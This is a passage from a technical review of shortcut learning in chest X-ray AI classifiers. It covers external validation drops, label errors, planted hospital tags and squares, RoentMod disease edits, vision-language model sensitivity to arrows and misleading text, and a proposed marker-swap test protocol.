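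They advise against retraining a network on images from the hospital that will use it, because the network would learn local labelling habits that may not match what the images show. They suggest instead showing each prediction with its origin, such as "NIH Pneumonia".

### Recent external tests

Several newer studies found much smaller gaps than Rafferty and Rajan did. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* tested networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, some of which started from DINOv3, a large model trained on everyday photographs without labels. The networks' AUC was 0.009 to 0.027 lower on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert than in the internal test, compared with drops of 0.30 and 0.33 for the same collections in the table above.

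Large-scale pretraining doesn't explain the difference, because a network pretrained on ImageNet, an older and smaller set of photographs, lost only 0.009 on ChestX-ray14. Chapagai and colleagues also trained on ordinary NIH data and lost only 0.033 at Stanford. Something in Rafferty and Rajan's procedure, such as how they thinned out common findings or matched labels between collections, probably contributed to their AUCs as low as 0.51.

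Even a network trained at one hospital can work well at others. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, trained a commercial system on radiographs from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, drawn from a collection of 874,858. Its average AUC over nine conditions was 0.994 at that hospital and 0.970 on 5,992 images from 13 hospitals across Thailand.

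The training images were all standard PA views from digital machines, so the network couldn't learn to use differences between bedside and standard images as a shortcut. Radiologists had also corrected the training labels and confirmed the labels in both test sets. These choices may matter as much as the number of hospitals, although the study didn't test them separately. The drop in performance at other hospitals is larger than it looks, since the network ranked 3% of pairs wrongly there, about five times the roughly 0.6% at its own hospital.

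The features of large pretrained models still contain information about an image's source. According to *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier could use these features to identify the scanner's manufacturer with an accuracy of 0.857 among 15 manufacturers, and the institution with an accuracy of 0.466 among 37. As with smaller networks, the presence of this information in the features doesn't show that diagnoses depend on it.

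### Finding out why accuracy fell

A low external score can result from shortcuts, different labelling rules, different patients or a cut-off chosen at another hospital. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Keep the same | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-off | Network, images and labels | Set a new cut-off with images from the new hospital |
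| Labelling rules | Network and images | Have the same radiologists relabel images from both hospitals |
| Patients | Network, equipment and labelling rules | Compare patients of similar age, sex and severity, or swap the healthy group |
| Shortcuts | Patients and labels | Edit the suspected trait, or break its link with the disease in training |

**Cut-offs** are the easiest to check, because the AUC doesn't depend on them. The DenseNet-121 of Chapagai and colleagues detected 42.4% of oedema cases at the NIH but only one of 121 (0.8%) at Stanford. Its AUC for oedema at Stanford was still above 0.82, so it ranked patients fairly well, but the cut-off was too high. Rafferty and Rajan saw the opposite error in a ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14. Its AUC on PadChest was 0.882, but at the old cut-offs its sensitivity was 98.2% and its specificity only 17.5%, so it raised far too many false alarms.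 A new cut-off could largely fix both networks, but it can't fix one with an AUC of 0.51.

Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested four models that compare a radiograph with a written description of tuberculosis. For each model, they chose a cut-off that caught 95% of cases in one collection and applied it to four other sets of images. The models still caught 95% of cases in only four of the 16 tests, and in two of those four they did so by also flagging more than 95% of the patients without tuberculosis.

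**Labelling rules** can lower the AUC even of a perfect network. Two radiologists reviewed 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert for Rafferty and Rajan. One of them agreed with only 40% of the pneumonia labels in the MIMIC-CXR sample. If the other 60% of "pneumonia" images look just like the negative ones, a perfect network ranks them no better than chance, and its AUC is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

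A network could exceed this limit on its own collection by learning which healthy-looking images the labelling program tends to get wrong, but that knowledge might be useless elsewhere. Software caused many of the errors by misreading reports. In one case, it assigned a pneumonia label to the words "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". For CheXpert, the written report supported the radiologists in 64 of 70 disputed cases. The sample was small and contained equal numbers of each finding, so the error rates don't apply to the collections as a whole.

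How easily a model detects a disease can depend on which other patients are in the test set. Akhtar and colleagues kept the same 200 tuberculosis images and changed the comparison group from 800 healthy people to 800 people with other illnesses. The AUC fell for all four models, by between 0.075 and 0.306. MedSigLIP, a medical model from Google, had the largest drop, from 0.953 to 0.647. On images from Vietnam, its AUC was 0.918 against people with no findings but 0.331 against people with pneumonia. In about two thirds of pairs of one tuberculosis patient and one pneumonia patient, it therefore gave the pneumonia patient the higher tuberculosis score.

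This model seems to detect illness in general more than tuberculosis, so it would have done badly on a hospital ward with any scanner. A developer who moved it there from a screening programme might wrongly blame the ward's scanner for the drop in performance.

Shortcuts are the hardest cause to establish, and researchers often infer them only from the drop in performance that other causes don't explain. Testing a different network on the same outside images is a better approach. Akhtar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect tuberculosis, and its AUC was 0.999 on its own collection but 0.629 on each of two others. MedSigLIP scored 0.976 and 0.907 on those two collections, so their labels and patients can't have made the task impossible. All the patients without tuberculosis in the two outside collections also had normal radiographs, which should have made the task easier than the original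 one.

The ResNet-50 had therefore probably learned something specific to its training collection, although MedSigLIP may have had an advantage if its training data included some of these public images. Researchers would have to edit the images to identify what the ResNet-50 had learned.

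## Testing classifiers with inserted marks and edited radiographs

To find out which feature a classifier relies on, researchers change one thing in an image and see whether the diagnosis changes. They can insert a mark into test images and run an existing classifier on them. This tests the classifier itself, but they don't know beforehand whether it relies on the mark. They can also add a mark to the training images of one class and train a new classifier. Because they then know the mark is a shortcut, they can check whether a detection method finds it or a fix stops the classifier from relying on it.

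### A planted hospital tag

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, added a hospital tag to the lower left corner of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the CheXpert images labelled with an enlarged heart, and to none of the others. They tagged the test images in the same proportion, and the AUC rose with that proportion until it was almost 1. The tag alone would give an AUC of 0.60 at 20%, 0.75 at 50% and 0.90 at 80%, so relying on the tag can raise a classifier's score on an internal test.

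The researchers used the tag to compare six ways of explaining a classifier's decisions. They kept only images whose diagnosis flipped when they added or removed the tag, because the classifier clearly responded to the tag in those images. They then measured how much of the tag was among the 10% of pixels that each method ranked as most important. The two best methods were SHAP, which estimates how much each region contributes to the score, and Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its diagnoses on visible maps. Guided Backpropagation, an older method, gave the tag about the same importance whether or not the classifier relied on it.

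*Attri-Net* (2024) reports a later experiment that planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the images with an enlarged heart. The most important pixels in the classifier's overall map for the disease covered 74.7% of the text. Retraining with a penalty that steered the maps towards the centre of the image reduced this coverage to 0.2%. But the penalty acted directly on the maps, so it would be more convincing to count how many diagnoses still flip when someone adds the text.

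### Planted squares and noise

To test a fix for shortcut learning, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh trained networks to detect a collapsed lung using 2,914 CheXpert images, half of which showed the condition (*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*). They marked the diseased images with faint random noise, a small square in a fixed place or a small square in a random place. The noise imitates scanner differences, and the squares imitate hospital tokens and treatment devices.

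When the inner layers of a ResNet-18 were probed, confidence rose in earlier layers for noise than for squares. This is probably because noise is a simple texture, whereas the network has to combine several edges to recognise a square. Pedersen and colleagues later looked for the same pattern in MedCLIP.

The fix uses two networks. A "teacher" learns from a fifth of the original images, without marks. A "student" learns from the rest, with marks, and its loss includes a penalty at each chosen layer for differing from the teacher:

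penalty = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

*p* is the probability of disease from the student's probe, and *q* is the probability from the teacher's. If the teacher's probe gives 0.70, a student probability of 0.99 adds 0.31 to the loss, while 0.75 adds only 0.006. A square that pushes *p* close to 0 or 1 therefore raises the student's loss, even if the diagnosis is right.

These are the AUCs when every diseased training image had a mark:

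| Test images | Training | Noise | Fixed square | Random square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert, marks equally common in both classes | Clean images | 0.709 | 0.755 | 0.752 |
| | Marked images | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.554 |
| | Marked images and teacher | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.761 |
| CheXpert, no marks | Clean images | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| | Marked images | 0.491 | 0.599 | 0.704 |
| | Marked images and teacher | 0.741 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
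| MIMIC-CXR | Clean images | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| | Marked images | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.688 |
| | Marked images and teacher | 0.733 | 0.759 | 0.763 |

Without a teacher, the network trained on fixed squares detected every collapsed lung in test images with a square and none in images without one. The teacher reduced this difference in sensitivity from 100 percentage points to 8. When the inserted mark was noise instead of a square, the difference fell from 100 to only 38.

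The network trained on random squares had an AUC of 0.554 on images with marks and 0.704 on images without them. It had evidently learned some signs of disease, but the squares overrode them. If a network ranks every marked image above every unmarked one, the mark determines the ranking in half of the pairs, and that ranking is correct only half the time. Even if the network ranked the other half perfectly from the lungs, its AUC would be only 0.75.

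The teacher had to guide the student's inner layers. When it guided only the final output, the AUCs on the first set of test images were 0.606, 0.640 and 0.684. On MIMIC-CXR, the students trained on squares slightly outperformed the network trained on clean images, so the teacher may also have reduced overfitting to a small training set.

Clean images for the teacher are hard to find in practice. When Boland and colleagues put marks on 5% of the teacher's diseased images, the students did noticeably worse if the marks were noise or fixed squares. They still did well with random squares on 15% of those images. For hospital tokens, a developer could train the teacher on images from one hospital that treats both sick and healthy patients, provided that its portable machines don't add marks, but no such hospital exists in worst-case confounding.

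The AUC of the network trained on clean images also fell, from 0.754 to 0.709, when the test images contained noise. This network could not have learned the noise as a shortcut, so the noise must have obscured useful detail or otherwise disturbed the network. An insertion test therefore needs a control, because a changed diagnosis does not by itself prove that a classifier learned a shortcut.

### Adding a disease with RoentMod

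Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, edited radiographs to add a disease instead of a mark. They wanted to know whether classifiers that detect several diseases use one as a shortcut for another. RoentMod combines RoentGen, which generates chest radiographs from text and was developed on MIMIC-CXR, with a general program for editing images. It needs no further training and works in three steps:

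1. The program compresses a real radiograph and adds random noise. A strength setting from 0 to 1 controls how much the image can change.
2. RoentGen's network removes the noise in stages, guided by a prompt such as "left upper lobe mass". A second setting controls how closely it follows the prompt.
3. The program expands the result into a full image.

The team tried 100 combinations of settings on five images and chose a strength of 0.4 and a guidance value of 4. The paper lists these two values in the opposite order, but only the order given here fits its stated ranges. RoentMod does not use a mask to limit the edit, so it can change any part of the image.

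A radiologist and a radiology resident each reviewed 400 edited images without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% of the images realistic and found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases for six conditions. They found emphysema in only 76% of cases and lung nodules in only 70%, so the team dropped both conditions. The reviewers saw no real images for comparison, so the 93% may be too high.

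The edits often added features that were not in the prompt. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of images edited to show oedema, which is medically plausible, but also in 35% to 50% of images edited to show other conditions.

Cooke and colleagues then ran four existing models on normal radiographs and their edited versions, converting each score to a percentile to compare the models. Adding one disease raised the scores for others in all four models. In ElixrB, a large model from Google, the typical score for pneumonia or oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points, whichever disease the team had added. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points.

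Unrequested diseases explain some of this, since a model should give a higher score for an enlarged heart if the edit enlarged the heart. They probably don't explain all of it, because the reported changes are medians. A large median rise means that scores rose substantially for at least half of the images, but most unrequested diseases appeared in fewer than half. The team compared edited images with untouched originals, so some of the change may come from the editing itself. Passing the originals through the editor with a prompt for normal lungs would show how much.

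### Retraining on edited images

The team next trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH radiographs from 20,000 patients and 136,000 synthetic images. To make the synthetic images, they generated normal radiographs with RoentGen and edited copies of them with RoentMod. They compared the result with an existing network trained only on real NIH images:

| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edited images |
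| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Oedema | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

With the new network, the AUC rose by between 0.03 and 0.19 on NIH images. On PadChest images, which came from an outside hospital, it rose by between 0.01 and 0.11 for five findings and fell by 0.01 for masses. The average gain was 0.08 on NIH images and 0.03 on PadChest, and hernia accounted for more than half of the PadChest gain. The generalisation gap therefore grew, even though the average AUC improved on both datasets.

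Relying less on shortcuts may not be the main reason for these gains. The largest gains on NIH images were for hernia and oedema, which appear in only 191 and 268 of the collection's adult PA images. The synthetic training set contained about 16,000 images edited for each finding, so the network may have benefited from seeing more examples. The comparison network came from a public library, so its training may also have differed in other ways.

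In a repeat of the editing test, adding one disease raised the new network's scores for other diseases much less than before. The network instead tended to score a disease too low when another was present, probably because each prompt had asked for only one disease.

RoentMod edits findings rather than tokens, so these results don't show whether any of the models relies on hospital markers. A developer testing for that can still use parts of the method: comparing each radiograph with an edited copy, asking radiologists to check the edits, and adding edited images to the training set. Editing tokens is much simpler because the developer can paste the same marker onto radiographs of sick and healthy patients, knows exactly which pixels changed, and doesn't need a generative model.

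### Arrows and swapped images in vision-language models

Researchers have also used insertion to test vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, drew arrows on MIMIC-CXR images and asked ten such models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose the finding from 12 options. They counted only cases that a model had answered correctly without an arrow:

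switch rate = correct answers that became wrong / all answers that were correct before

An arrow pointing away from the disease changed 61.7% of correct answers on average, but an arrow pointing at the disease also changed 42.4%. Much of the effect came from the presence of an arrow rather than its position, although the two tests did not cover exactly the same cases. Of the answers that changed after a misplaced arrow, only 16.5% moved to the finding the arrow was meant to suggest, compared with 9% expected from choosing at random among the 11 wrong options.

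These models did poorly even without arrows, scoring 8.3% to 35.8%, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which could change for almost any reason. Each model also had few correct answers, between 20 and 86, and fewer still for the arrow tests.

Misleading text in the prompt had a stronger effect. A false preliminary note changed 78.1% of correct answers, and 85.3% of those switched to the finding in the note. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that conflicting text reduced accuracy to between 0.17 and 0.34, while swapping in a radiograph with the opposite diagnosis rarely overturned a correct answer. Both studies supplied the text alongside the image, so neither shows how models respond to text burned into the pixels.

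In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same but replaced the whole radiograph with another patient's, once with the same diagnosis and once with the opposite one. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the diagnosis was the opposite, but also 25.7% when it was the same. The difference, 22.7 percentage points, measures how well its answers followed the disease.

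LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so its answers never changed. It would pass any marker test but is useless for diagnosis. A test of a repaired classifier therefore also has to show that the classifier still responds to disease.

### A protocol for a repaired classifier

None of these experiments pasted real tokens from several hospitals onto chest radiographs, but they and the marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues suggest how to do it. Suppose pneumonia is common in the training images from hospital A and rare in those from hospital B. If the classifier still uses the token, pasting A's token onto a B image should raise the image's pneumonia score, and pasting B's token onto an A image should lower it.

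1. **Collect marks.** Cut out many markers and pieces of burned-in text from every source. Use images absent from training, and include any boxes or inpainted patches that the repair leaves behind.
2. **Choose the images.** Take several hundred test images or more from each source, with and without disease, and only one per patient.
3. **Insert the marks.** Replace the marker in each image with one from another source, without covering the lungs.
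4. **Add controls.** In copies of the same image, replace the marker with an unmarked patch from the other source, and with a marker from a different image of its own source. Keep the size and position the same.
5. **Run the whole system.** If the repair includes a masking tool or lung segmentation, insert the mark before that step. Then repeat the test without it, to see whether the classifier itself still responds.
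6. **Count the flips.** Record how many diagnoses cross the cut-off with the marker and with each control, and how far the log odds move.
7. **Check the test.** Run it on the classifier from before the repair, which should fail if it relied on the tokens. Also confirm that the repaired classifier still separates sick from healthy patients.

The unmarked patch controls for the loss of the original marker, the edges of the pasted rectangle and the other scanner's texture. The marker from the same source controls for replacing one letter with another. Lotfinia and colleagues used a similar control when they blacked out either the diseased area or an area of the same size elsewhere.

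Suppose a developer pastes A's markers onto 1,000 images from B that the classifier calls healthy. Let *b* be the number of images that flip only with the marker, *c* the number that flip only with the unmarked patch, and *n* the number of images. Then

excess flip rate = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

standard error = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n*

The results, which are invented for illustration, might be:

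| | Flips with marker | Flips with unmarked patch | *b* | *c* | Excess flip rate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the repair | 180 | 30 | 160 | 10 | 15.0% (12.6% to 17.4%) |
| After the repair | 40 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 1.0% (−0.2% to 2.2%) |

The repair has removed most of the effect, but the marker could still be changing up to about 2% of these diagnoses. Inserting the marker after the repair flips 40 diagnoses, but an unmarked control patch flips 30, so the count of 40 alone overstates the marker's effect. Developers should calculate the rate separately for each source, because an average could hide one hospital whose token still affects the classifier.

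If no predictions flip in a test of *n* images, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 images and 0.3% for 1,000.

Counting only flipped diagnoses can also miss a strong effect. In the main pair of images that DeGrave and colleagues tested, the negative image with the new marker scored just below even odds, so its diagnosis would not have flipped at a cut-off of 0.5. The protocol therefore also records the change in log odds.

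### What an insertion test can miss

An insertion test detects only the marks that somebody thought to insert. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues similarly note that finding shortcuts by labelling images or reviewing a model's errors depends on what the reviewer knows and can see. Developers can widen the search by pasting random patches from across each source's images and inspecting the patches that change the score most. This would still miss a shortcut spread thinly across the image.

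Scanner noise and processing can't be cut out and pasted like a letter. In the MedCLIP case, Pedersen and colleagues could not separate scanner noise from the "R" marker. Erasing the "R" would test the marker, but testing the noise would require redrawing the whole image, which could also change the anatomy.

The classifier may also respond to traces of the edit. A pasted patch can have a faint edge or the wrong grain, and generated images can contain changes that people can't see, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. Controls help only if they leave the same traces. A bright letter on a dark background may have a more visible edge than an unmarked patch, so a meaningless bright shape would be a useful extra control.

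Traces left by editing can also make a classifier look better than it is. If developers try to correct a classifier's reliance on markers by training it on images with pasted markers, it may learn to ignore markers with pasted edges but still use the original markers. Testing with a different editing method would reduce the risk of overrating the classifier.

In practice, hospital A's marker never appears on hospital B's images. A classifier might use the marker only when the surrounding texture also looks like A's, and it would then pass the test on B's images while still relying on the marker in A's. Developers should therefore also erase the markers from A's images, fill the gaps with matching background and check whether the pneumonia scores fall.
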